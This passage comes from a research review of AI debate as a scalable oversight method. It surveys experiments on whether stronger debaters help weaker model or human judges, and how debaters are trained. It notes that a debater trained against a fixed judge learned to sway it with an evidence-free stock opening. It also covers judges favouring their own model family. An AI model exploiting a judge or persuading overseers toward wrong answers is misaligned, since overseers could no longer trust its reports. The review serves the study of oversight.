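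Arnesen and colleagues call the relation between skill and accuracy ambiguous for the strongest debaters, those at the level of GPT-4. The tournament was poorly suited to finding a trend among them because the GPT-4-Turbo versions hardly differed in strength. Best-of-32 did no better than best-of-16, perhaps because the researchers also raised the temperature for the larger sample and got stranger drafts. Each accuracy figure came from 400 questions and has a standard error of about two percentage points, which could easily hide a small improvement. The lack of a clear trend is therefore weak evidence that persuasion had stopped helping, but the experiment also gives little reason to expect further gains from debaters stronger than GPT-4-Turbo.

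The human results have the same limitation. Khan and colleagues found that people were less accurate with the two lower-rated debaters, built on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 debaters. But these models were also less capable, and the judges saw a different set of 32 questions.

The earlier GPT-4 experiments come closer to holding capability fixed. While preparing the main human test, the researchers ran a series of trials with GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo debaters, at first without selection and later with best-of-4 or critiques. Judge accuracy in debates without questions ranged from 86% to 92% across these trials and the main test. The main test used the strongest selection, and its accuracy was 88%, near the bottom of that range. These results show no rise from selection, but they don't rule out an effect on human accuracy, because the trials also differed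 in their questions, prompts and word limits.

The experiment gives good evidence that better debaters, which here include better models, led to more accurate verdicts on these stories. The evidence that persuasiveness itself was responsible is weaker and comes from language-model judges. Because best-of-N resembles training only in some respects, even a clear result from varying N would leave the effect of training uncertain.

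### Choosing the right quotation

Debaters using best-of-N or critique-and-refinement included more verified quotations on average than the same model using neither method. The preference model's input showed which quotations had passed the check, so the draft it rated most persuasive was often the one that gave the judge more reliable evidence.

Khan and colleagues tested the value of quotations. With best-of-16 debaters, GPT-4-Turbo was most accurate when it saw quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone. The arguments apparently helped the debater with the wrong answer more than its opponent. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had similarly found that arguments by human writers added nothing to the quotations. Of 16 human judges surveyed from Khan and colleagues' study, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

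Poor quotation also explains many of the wrong verdicts. Khan and colleagues read every transcript that a human judge had got wrong and recorded the causes, often more than one per transcript. In 67% of these debates, the debater with the correct answer had used evidence badly. Often it had failed to quote a sentence from the story that would have settled the question. In 26%, that debater failed to respond properly to its opponent, and in 25% the judge overlooked or misread something. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with any quotation.

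A more capable reader would probably avoid the most common failing, which may partly explain why the better models produced more accurate verdicts. Best-of-N can help only if at least one draft contains the decisive sentence. Even then, the preference model may prefer a draft with a weaker quotation and a smoother explanation, because it has not read the story.

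## Strong debaters on other tasks and before weaker judges

The main evidence that stronger debaters lead to more accurate verdicts comes from debates about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read, where a stronger debater can help by finding a better quotation. On a maths problem, the judge sees everything the debaters see, so a stronger debater would have to help in some other way.

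Researchers have since held debates about general knowledge, logic, mathematics, code and recent science. Some varied the strength of the debaters, which tests whether stronger debaters make judges more accurate. Others kept one strong debater and changed the judge or the task. Those experiments can show when a strong debater helps a weaker judge, but not whether a stronger debater would help more.

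### Nine kinds of question

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran debates on nine question sets, with 128 questions from each. In three sets, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see: a *QuALITY* story, a Wikipedia article, or an expert's explanation of a hard science question. Another five sets had no hidden text and covered school and college exams, common misconceptions, the same hard science questions without the explanation, grade-school maths, and logic puzzles built from invented facts. The ninth set had exam questions with images, which the judge could also see.

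Every question had one right answer and one wrong one. When a question had several wrong options, the researchers picked one at random, whereas Khan and colleagues had picked the most tempting. For the maths problems, a model wrote 32 short programs per problem, and the researchers kept one that gave the right result and one that did not. For the logic puzzles, they made the wrong answer by reversing some of the statements in a correct chain of reasoning.

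The main experiments used the same debater, Gemini Pro 1.5, with four judges of different ability. It argued both sides for three rounds, using the best of four drafts each time. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all three types of task, but comparing debate with the judge answering alone is a better test.

| Judge | Debate compared with judge alone, hidden text | Debate compared with judge alone, no hidden text |
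|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and Pro 1.5 had little to gain on questions without a hidden text because it was judging copies of itself. That leaves GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 as the most informative judges for studying oversight, and debate helped them a little or not at all. All four judges did better when they could read the hidden text than with any debate.

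### Ratings and accuracy by task

To vary debater strength, Kenton and colleagues took the five debaters from their one-turn tournament and compared their Elo ratings with the accuracy of a Pro 1.5 judge. On questions with a hidden text, the judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. On questions without one, the debaters differed little in rating or in judge accuracy. The overall effect was positive but small, and less consistent than the one Khan and colleagues reported. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the earlier result may not hold up well outside *QuALITY*.

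The flat result on questions without a hidden text is hard to interpret, because a judge who ignored the debaters would produce it too. Suppose the judge ignores the arguments and picks the right answer 80% of the time from prior knowledge. Every debater then wins 80% of the time when defending the right answer and 20% when defending the wrong one, which averages to 50%. All debaters get the same rating, and judge accuracy is 80% whoever is arguing.

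The same example shows how a debater could seem to gain from arguing for the truth even when the judge reaches the right answer without its help. If the judge is 80% accurate, the correct-side rating is 241 points above the incorrect-side rating on the usual scale. Kenton and colleagues found that arguing for the right answer was an advantage, particularly on questions without a hidden text. Judges did little better on those questions with debate than alone, so much of the advantage probably came from what they already knew.

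### Selecting among four drafts

Four of the five debaters were different models, so most comparisons in the tournament mixed differences in persuasiveness with differences in capability. The fifth was Pro 1.5 with best-of-4, so comparing it with plain Pro 1.5 holds the model fixed. Selection raised the debater's rating but did not significantly raise judge accuracy. In the three-round debates, using one draft instead of four also made no substantial difference. Kenton and colleagues called this a mildly negative sign for debate training, because best-of-N is meant as a proxy for it.

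It is only a mild sign, since choosing among four drafts applies little optimization pressure. Khan and colleagues had used the judge's own model to choose, while Kenton and colleagues had the debater's model compare the drafts directly, so with weaker judges the chosen draft may not have been the one the judge would have found most convincing. But in the tournament Pro 1.5 both selected the drafts and judged the debates, so a mismatch between selector and judge cannot explain why its rating rose and accuracy did not.

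Neither cutting the debates from three rounds to one nor showing the judge six examples had a significant effect on accuracy. Asking the judge to reason step by step before the verdict either made no difference or lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weaker judges who reason for themselves disregard the debaters' reasoning, which may be better than their own.

### Errors a better debater would not fix

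Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that the Pro 1.5 judge got wrong, half about logic puzzles and half about common misconceptions. In 11 of the 12 logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error. The honest debater often correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use the point. Only one of these mistakes came from poor debating by the honest debater.

The mistakes about misconceptions were more varied. Six questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater interpreted them to suit its answer. The honest debater argued badly in two debates, and in two others the judge paid too little attention and let the dishonest debater narrow the question. Of the remaining two mistakes, one was a logical error by the judge, and the other came in a debate that depended on facts the judge could not check.

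A better honest debater would therefore most clearly have helped in three of the 24 debates. In the reading debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, the honest debater had used evidence badly in 67%. The two samples are small and one had human judges, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it offers a reason why debater strength might matter less on logic than on reading. A judge who can't see the story depends on the debaters to find the decisive sentence, whereas a judge who can see the whole logic problem may still reason incorrectly even after a debater has explained it well.

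### When the debater picks the answer

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues also studied debaters defending the answer their model would have chosen. They selected the debates they had already run in which a debater's assigned answer matched its own, and did the same for consultancy. In consultancy, judges tended to accept the chosen answer whether it was right or wrong. When the debater faced an opponent, judges accepted right answers somewhat less often but rejected wrong ones much more often.

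Debate did not make judges more accurate overall than consultancy did. Judges were more accurate with the consultant on questions with a hidden text, and accuracy was about equal in the two formats on the others. Suppose a debater chooses the right answer 90% of the time, and adding an opponent raises the judge's rejection rate by 5 percentage points for right answers and 30 points for wrong ones. The judge loses 4.5 points of accuracy on the right answers and gains 3 on the wrong ones, for a net loss of 1.5. The more often a strong debater is right, the better a judge scores by agreeing with it. For training, though, Kenton and colleagues care more about catching the wrong answers.

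### Grade-school maths

Another set of experiments in 2024 tested the link only on grade-school maths word problems. The researchers generated 100 wrong answers, each with a false proof, to set against the right ones. Seven models, ranging from Meta's Llama 2 7B to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each debated all the others. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o judged the debates.

Debater strength varied widely here, but more persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat the judge answering alone. With 100 questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of up to five percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. The debaters also had only one turn each, so they had little chance to answer each other.

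The judges' preferences may also have weakened the link. The GPT-3.5 Turbo judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater, although that debater's opponents included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Llama 2 7B judge sided most often with the larger Llama 2 model. Both GPT judges ranked the Llama 2 7B debater last, but neither Llama judge did. This is better evidence of family favouritism than the 2024 tournament gave, because judges from two families disagreed in the way we would expect if they favoured their own. If a rating partly measures how much a debater resembles the judge, it is less likely to track accuracy.

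The flat debater line that Engels and colleagues found on the misconception questions fits these results, since that task had no hidden text either. So in 2024 and 2025, almost all the evidence that stronger debaters help came from tasks where they had text to quote.

### Stronger models on code and logic

In 2026, Elasky and colleagues studied the narrower question of when a critic helps a weaker judge tell whether a stronger model's answer is right. They used 976 competitive-programming problems, whose answers they could check by running tests, and 120 abstract grid puzzles from the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. The judge saw the full problem and the full proposed answer.

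The experiment used five pairs of models. Each pair had its own debater and judge, so no judge faced debaters of different strengths, and the experiment does not test the link between debater strength and judge accuracy. The last column below gives the change, in percentage points, in the judge's macro-F1 when a critic joined the consultant.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change from consultancy to debate |
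|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

Debate helped in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. In those three, the judge approved fewer wrong answers, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and rejected about as many right ones as before. The critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input that would make the program fail.

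The size of some of these gains depends on the judge's prompt and the metric. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points because the judge did better with the consultant alone. Debate still clearly improved plain accuracy for the three successful pairs, by about 8 to 11 points, even though accuracy penalizes consultancy judges for over-approving less than macro-F1 does.

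### Why debate helped some judges and not others

The difference in solving ability within a pair does not explain why debate helped some pairs and not others. On code, debate helped the pair with the smallest difference, 8.5 percentage points, and failed for the pair with the largest, 13.2. Every debater was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that does not explain the results either.

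The three successful pairs were the ones in which the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues measured this by having the critic label each answer before the speeches and the judge label it after seeing only the answer. In the smaller Qwen pair, the critic's macro-F1 was only 0.7 points higher than the judge's, and in the gpt-oss pair it was slightly lower.

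Judges in the successful pairs also behaved differently from the others. Elasky and colleagues read transcripts that ended in correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. Judges in the successful pairs did so at least 78% of the time in every format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smallest Qwen judge did so in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. Once a critic had spoken, these judges tended to summarise the two positions instead of checking them.

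The researchers treat this as a hypothesis because there were only five pairs. The better critic and the checking judge always appeared together, so the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough alone. The successful pairs were also the most capable models.

It is unclear how much the successful judges checked for themselves. Their macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's, as it would if they had copied its opinion. In a later breakdown for the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was about 88% when the critic was right and 47% when it was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because the critic probably made its mistakes on harder questions. But a judge that works through the steps and then adopts the critic's conclusion provides little independent supervision.

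### Maths, and a minimum level for judges

In June 2026, the same researchers added three sets of competition maths problems. Debate beat consultancy for two of three model pairs, bringing the total to five successes out of eight. The maths results look different when the baseline is a judge who saw only the proposed answer and no speeches. These are the judges' macro-F1 scores.

| Maths debater and judge | Answer only | With consultant's defence | With full debate |
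|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

The consultant made every judge worse. With debate, the gpt-oss judge did only as well as it would have with no help, and the smallest Qwen judge did worse than with the answer alone. Only the larger Qwen pair gained from debate by this standard, and its gain was 4.9 points instead of 15.5. The three successes on code and grid puzzles hold up much better, with gains over the answer alone of 17 points for the larger Qwen pair, 19 for Gemini and 15 for Claude Opus.

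The researchers concluded that debate helps only when the judge is above some minimum level of capability. Judges below it repeat the arguments without testing them, and make elementary arithmetic errors when they try to test them. This level depends on the task and is not the same as being able to solve the problem. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the grid puzzles and still gained a great deal from debate, while Qwen3-4B solved 52% of the programming problems and gained nothing. Checking whether a proposed rule fits a grid can be much easier than finding the rule.

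Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the original three successful pairs, judges who saw only the answer and the opening critique reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Extra rounds had also added little in the work of Khan and colleagues and in the 2024 experiments. Rebuttals may matter more in training, where Kenton and colleagues later found that an extra turn for the proposer partly made up for a weaker judge.

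A critic who may agree with the proposer is also an easier test than the debate Irving and colleagues proposed. The critic had no reward for winning, and the judge could learn a lot just from which side it took. The experiment is good evidence that a second opinion from a stronger model helps some judges, but much weaker evidence about critics that are trying to persuade.

### The same debater before people and models

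*QuALITY* judges started with almost no idea of the answer, but real supervisors often already have opinions, some of which are wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, examines whether debate can correct such opinions. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about and wrote ten pairs of claims on each, with one true and one false claim in every pair. For example, a person who thinks that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is also likely to believe that US policy on them in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market.

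Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of all 100 pairs, with three turns of at most 100 words, and had no hidden text to quote from. The researchers varied the judges but not the debater, so the study does not test the link between debater strength and accuracy either. Each debater had to keep its argument consistent with a broader true or false view of the topic. This stopped the debaters from ending up with the same position in different words, but it may also have made the false side harder to defend.

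The study divided 507 non-expert human participants among five conditions. About half began with the correct general view and half with the wrong one. When people judged a single debate alone, their accuracy on the specific claims rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

The headline figures correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers among 92 people, a fairly small group. The 95% confidence interval around 57.6% runs from roughly 47% to 68%, so these judges may not have done better than chance. Their initial accuracy also happened to be well below 50%, and some of the rise could be a return toward that level. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before a group discussion. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, though neither change was significant. Averaged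 over the three groups, the gain is about ten percentage points, which seems a more cautious estimate than 16.

Even 63% is far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues' human judges reached. Those judges were hand-picked and saw verified quotations, whereas these participants could rely only on what the debaters told them. Confidence was still informative, since 74% of the people who read a debate and were at least 75% confident afterwards were right. When several people's verdicts were combined by vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and discussing the question in a group did not improve on this.

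### Model judges who already know the answer

The model judges had a very different starting point, because most of them could already answer most of the questions correctly without any instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
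| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Two other small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, also lost accuracy, though not significantly. Gemma's result is the most striking, because its accuracy was well above chance before the debate and fell to about 50% after it. A judge that follows whichever side sounds better will end up near 50% if both sides are equally persuasive, whatever its initial accuracy.

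The researchers also tried to give model judges the wrong opinions that people had, by instructing each judge to hold either the correct or the incorrect general view. This lowered starting accuracy to about 50%. After the debate, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o, but barely changed for the other three large models. When told to hold the incorrect view, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it.

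The paper's title makes the contrast between people and models sound cleaner than it is. Two of the five large models gained seven to ten points under these conditions, much like the human groups. A model that keeps to a false belief in its instructions may also just be following those instructions, while a mistaken person has none to follow. Still, the results show that an experiment with model judges can give the wrong idea, in either direction, of how people would respond to the same debates.

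### What kind of gap helps the judge

How far the debater was ahead of the judge does not explain how much debate helped in these results. Opus 4.5 was far ahead of both the human participants and Gemma 3 4B on the topics it argued about, but the people became more accurate and Gemma became much less accurate. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pairs, Opus 4.5 was itself the weaker judge, and it gained from a critic only one version newer.

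A simple model helps to separate two things that the word "gap" covers. Suppose a judge working alone is right with probability $a$, and the critic's opinion is right with probability $c$. If the judge adopts the critic's opinion on a fraction $k$ of questions, chosen without regard to who is right, then

$$\text{gain in judge accuracy}=k\,(c-a)$$

If the critic is right 90% of the time, the judge is right 70% of the time on its own and $k$ is one half, the judge's accuracy rises by ten percentage points. There is no gain if the judge ignores the critic or is already as accurate as the critic, as Pro 1.5 was when it judged copies of itself. The judge will gain more than the formula gives if it can tell when the critic is right, and less if it is easily misled.

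The formula also shows that a judge will do very badly by copying the opinion of a critic that wants to win, because such a critic objects to every answer and is wrong whenever the proposer is right. The judge has to decide whether the objection itself holds. A persuasive opponent can therefore help only a judge who is able to check its objections, whereas an honest expert can also help a judge who merely defers.

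On this account, a stronger debater should help when it can turn its advantage into something the judge can verify. A quotation works well because a program can confirm it. An input that makes code fail works almost as well because the judge can trace how the code handles it. Pointing out a flaw in a logical argument is less useful if the judge cannot follow the argument, and in the 2024 logic debates the judge often missed the flaw even when the debater had explained it. Small judge models seem to be bad at such checking on many tasks. Gemma 7B in 2024 and Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B in 2026 all failed to benefit from debates about problems they could see in full, and sometimes did worse than they would have alone.

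Better debate rules might make the judge's job easier. In most of these debates, the speakers could argue however they liked within a word limit, unlike in the recursive debates that the OpenAI team designed in 2019. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine the limits of the free-form approach in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

The effect of debater strength also remains partly untested. The 2024 tournaments varied the debaters, but on tasks without a hidden text the judges could often answer correctly without the debate or could not follow the argument, so better debaters could do little to help. The 2026 experiments found judges that could benefit, but paired each with only one debater. A direct test would pair one of those judges, such as Gemini 3 Flash on grid puzzles, with a series of increasingly strong debaters.

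## Training debaters to win from assigned sides

Best-of-N can only pick from arguments the model already writes. Training changes the model so that it writes more arguments like the ones that won. This can make a debater more persuasive than selection alone, but it also gives the model more chances to learn which misleading arguments persuade a particular judge.

Two projects trained debaters to argue assigned sides of *QuALITY* questions, one at Anthropic in 2023 and one at New York University in 2024. Both produced more persuasive debaters, but only the New York University project found that judges became more accurate as the debaters improved.

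### Anthropic's 2023 experiment

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) asked whether models like Claude 2 were capable enough for research on debate. In Anthropic's earlier attempts, models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. Radhakrishnan therefore had each debater write a single argument without seeing the other side's, and try to answer the most obvious objections in advance. The judge could not see the story being debated, but a program marked which quotations from it were genuine.

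One model wrote the arguments for both answers, and the judge gave them probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$. Each argument's reward was the difference between the judge's raw scores for the two answers, which is the same as

$$r_A=\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B},\qquad r_B=-r_A$$

If the judge gives answer A an 80% probability, the argument for A gets a reward of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, and the argument for B gets −1.39. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), then makes arguments like the first more likely and those like the second less likely. The rewards do not depend on which answer is correct.

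In the first runs the judge stayed fixed, and the debater learned to exploit it. When defending a wrong answer, the debater always began by saying that the other answer might seem correct at first glance, but the passage better supported its own. This opening swayed the judge, although it contained no evidence. Radhakrishnan then trained the judge alongside the debater, using 1,586 questions with known answers, to pick the correct answer from the two arguments. After that, the opening was no longer a problem.

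The trained judge did better on 500 new questions. For comparison, Radhakrishnan also trained a judge that saw only the questions and answer choices.

| Training steps | Judge with arguments | Judge without arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

These figures pool debaters of different strengths, so they show that the judge got better at evaluating debates, but not that stronger debaters helped it. To test the effect of debater strength, Radhakrishnan compared each judge's accuracy on self-play matches from debaters with different Elo ratings. Ratings rose with training and rose further with best-of-N, but accuracy was not strongly related to rating. Training must therefore have helped the correct and incorrect sides about equally.

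Radhakrishnan suspected that the models were not yet capable enough for the effect to appear, and did not think the result should count much against debate. Judges also made many more mistakes when the debater with the wrong answer had the higher rating. Such mismatches reduced the trained judge's accuracy too, but by less.

### Retraining the judge

Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters and consultants separately, starting from the same Llama 3 model. They retrained the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, only once, before debater training began, to correct two faults.

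The first fault was poor calibration. A calibrated judge is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident when asked for a percentage, which made its confidence a poor training reward. The second fault was a tendency to agree with consultants. Before retraining, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with 72% of them, which would have made debate look better than it should.

Arnesen et al. fine-tuned the judge on 851 debates and 760 consultancies from earlier studies by Michael et al. and Khan et al. The judge learned to predict the human judges' verdicts and confidence, even though roughly 10% of those verdicts were wrong. The researchers measured its confidence by the probability it gave to each debater's name as the next word, because this was better calibrated than the percentage it wrote.

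They also told the judge in its consultancy prompt that half of all consultants defend the wrong answer, and instructed it to side against a consultant whose arguments were weaker than it would expect for a correct answer. The retrained judge was more accurate and better calibrated in both formats.

### Generating pairs of speeches

The base Llama model could process only about 8,000 tokens, and some of the stories have more than 10,000, so the researchers used a version that accepts 262,000. They first fine-tuned it to imitate good debaters, using 564 speeches by people and 2,010 by GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 selection. They mixed in ordinary instruction-following examples to preserve the model's ability to follow prompts. Debate training started from this model.

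The next stage used self-play. A debate had two turns. Both debaters wrote their opening speeches without seeing each other's, then read both openings and wrote a second speech each. To find out which speeches worked, Arnesen and colleagues branched the debates:

1. They pick one side as the target. In the first turn, the target writes two different speeches and its opponent writes one. This gives two versions of the debate.
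2. In the second turn of each version, the target again writes two speeches and the opponent one. There are now four complete debates.
3. The judge reads all four and gives its confidence in the target's answer.
4. A second-turn speech appears in only one debate, so its score is the judge's confidence at the end of that debate. A first-turn speech appears in two, so its score is the average of the two confidences.

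Each branched debate yields three pairs of speeches, one from the first turn and two from the second. Both speeches in a pair defend the same answer at the same point in the debate, so the difference in their scores reflects how well they argue rather than which side is easier to defend. Repeating this with the other side as the target gives six pairs per question, or 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions.

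The researchers did this twice. For the second round, they generated new pairs with the model from the first round, combined them with the old ones, and trained the imitation model again from the beginning.

### How preference training uses the scores

The researchers trained the debater on these pairs with a version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO makes the better speech in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely, while limiting how far the model moves from a frozen copy of the model it started from.

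Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model in training gives to speech $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the probability under the frozen copy. The model's preference for speech $y_0$ over speech $y_1$ is

$$P_\theta=\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

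The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The expression in square brackets measures how much more the model has come to favour $y_0$ over $y_1$ since training began. It starts at zero, so $P_\theta$ starts at 50%.

Standard DPO knows only which speech is better and pushes $P_\theta$ toward 100%. Arnesen and colleagues also knew by how much the judge preferred one speech, so they set a target that depends on the two scores $r(y_0)$ and $r(y_1)$:

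$$P=\sigma\big(\gamma\,[\,r(y_0)-r(y_1)\,]\big)$$

The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is the cross-entropy between target and preference:

$$\mathcal{L}=-P\log P_\theta-(1-P)\log(1-P_\theta)$$

It is lowest when $P_\theta$ equals $P$. For debate, the researchers used $\gamma=7$ and $\beta=0.5$.

In an invented example, the target writes two opening speeches. The debates that follow the first speech end with the judge 80% and 70% confident in the target's answer, so that speech scores 0.75. The debates that follow the second end at 60% and 50%, so it scores 0.55. The difference is 0.20, and the target preference is $\sigma(7\times0.20)=\sigma(1.4)$, or about 80%.

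At the start, $P_\theta$ is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Training reduces the loss to its minimum of 0.50 by raising the expression in square brackets to $1.4/0.5=2.8$, which makes the odds of writing the first speech instead of the second about 16 times what they were. If the expression rises to 6, $P_\theta$ is 95% and the loss rises again to 0.64. Under standard DPO, the loss would keep falling as the expression increased.

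The second-turn pair that ended at 80% and 70% has a target of only 67%, because the judge barely distinguished the two speeches. Such small differences may be noise, and the softer target keeps the model from learning too much from them.

The full loss has another small term, meant to directly raise the probability of the better speech. Without it, training could lower the probability of both speeches, as long as it lowered the worse one's faster. The published formula gives this term a plus sign, which would lower the better speech's probability, so the sign is probably a misprint.

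Arnesen and colleagues also tried other ways of turning the judge's confidence into a score. One was its logit, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which resembles the reward in Radhakrishnan's experiment. This score rises more when a judge's confidence goes from 95% to 99% than when it goes from 50% to 80%. After one round of training, debaters trained with the logit score beat those trained with standard DPO in 71% of debates, but won 42% of debates against those trained with the confidence itself.

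### Stronger debaters, more accurate verdicts

The researchers tested checkpoints from the second round on 433 hard questions whose stories did not appear in the training transcripts. As the debaters' win rate against an average checkpoint rose from 31% to 67%, judge accuracy in self-play rose by four percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶).

Seventeen extra correct verdicts out of 433 could not produce such a small p-value by themselves, so the test presumably pools many debates from several checkpoints. The trend therefore looks reliable for these questions, but its size on other material is much less certain.

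The judge's accuracy rose even though the debaters were trained only to win. The judge had never seen a transcript from these debaters, so it could not have improved by getting used to their style. But the judge was a far more capable model than the debaters, and the debaters' only advantage over it was access to the story. The result is good evidence that a strong judge can benefit when weak debaters are trained to win, but it is less informative about weak judges.

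Consultants also became more persuasive. The judge sided with the imitation-trained consultant 36% of the time and with the final one about half the time (the paper gives both 50% and 52%). Arnesen and colleagues suspect the 36% figure was so low because the judge, trained on transcripts of people and GPT-4-Turbo, distrusted a weaker speaker. Judge accuracy showed no clear trend.

Khan and colleagues found that accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, but their judge agreed with almost every consultant, which may explain the drop. That explanation does not apply to the retrained judge. At a consultant win rate of 36%, accuracy can be at most 86%, and at 50% it can reach 100%. Accuracy could therefore have risen as the consultants improved, but it did not. Their persuasion seems to have helped right and wrong answers about equally.

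### What the opponent contributes

In debate, unlike ordinary consultancy, the judge sees a case for both answers, can compare them directly, and reads each side's reply to the other. Arnesen and colleagues separated the effects of these differences with two new forms of consultancy.

In ensembled consultancy, one consultant argues for each answer in a separate conversation, and the researchers average the judge's probabilities. Suppose the judge is 70% confident in the consultant arguing for the right answer and 60% confident in the one arguing for the wrong answer. In ordinary consultancy, the judge would be right in the first conversation and wrong in the second. Averaging gives the right answer a probability of $(70\%+40\%)/2=55\%$, so the combined verdict is correct. Averaging therefore removes the effect of a judge trusting every consultant a little too much.

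In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together before deciding. The only difference from debate is that neither consultant has seen the other's arguments.

The table gives judge accuracy averaged over the training checkpoints. Arnesen and colleagues called a question easier if the imitation-trained debater chose the right answer when it could pick a side. It chose the right answer 66% of the time.

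| Format | All questions | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Four points of debate's nine-point advantage over single consultancy come from having a case for each answer, and three come from reading the cases side by side. Only the last two points could come from rebuttal, and they could also come from a difference in training. The debaters had trained against an opponent, while the model used in all three consultancy formats had trained to persuade the judge without one.

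A separate experiment with one-turn debates isolates this difference in training. When each side speaks only once, neither can reply to the other, so debate and double consultancy give the judge the same kind of transcript. Early in training, the judge was equally accurate in both. In the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, although the difference from the final consultancy checkpoint was not significant. Training against an opponent made the debaters' speeches more informative, even though they never saw the opponent's speeches.

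Debate's advantage over double consultancy came almost entirely from the harder questions, those the debater would have answered incorrectly. There were only about 150 of these, so the pattern may not hold up, but they are also the questions on which an overseer would most want help. Judge accuracy rose with debater skill on both easier and harder questions.

### What the models learned to do

The final debater quoted 96% more words in its speeches than the imitation-trained model did. Consultants quoted 70% less, though this change was barely significant. They also grew repetitive, and 98% of the quoted material in the final consultant's second speech had already appeared in its first.

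An opponent makes unsupported claims riskier. If one side asserts that a character is greedy and the other quotes three lines in which he gives money away, the judge can see which side has evidence. A consultant has no opponent, so a confident tone may work just as well as evidence. This may be why the consultants' win rates carried over to GPT-4o much less well than the debaters' did, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.98 respectively.

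Quotation may also explain why Radhakrishnan found no clear benefit from stronger debaters. Debaters could quote as much as they liked, and the amount they quoted barely changed during training. If judges learn mostly from quotations, the Claude debaters may have been giving them about as much evidence at the start of training as at the end, while the small Llama model had a lot to learn. The absence of rebuttals is a less likely explanation, because accuracy also rose with debater skill in Arnesen and colleagues' one-turn debates. The two experiments differed in so many other ways that neither explanation is well supported.

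### Human feedback without an opponent

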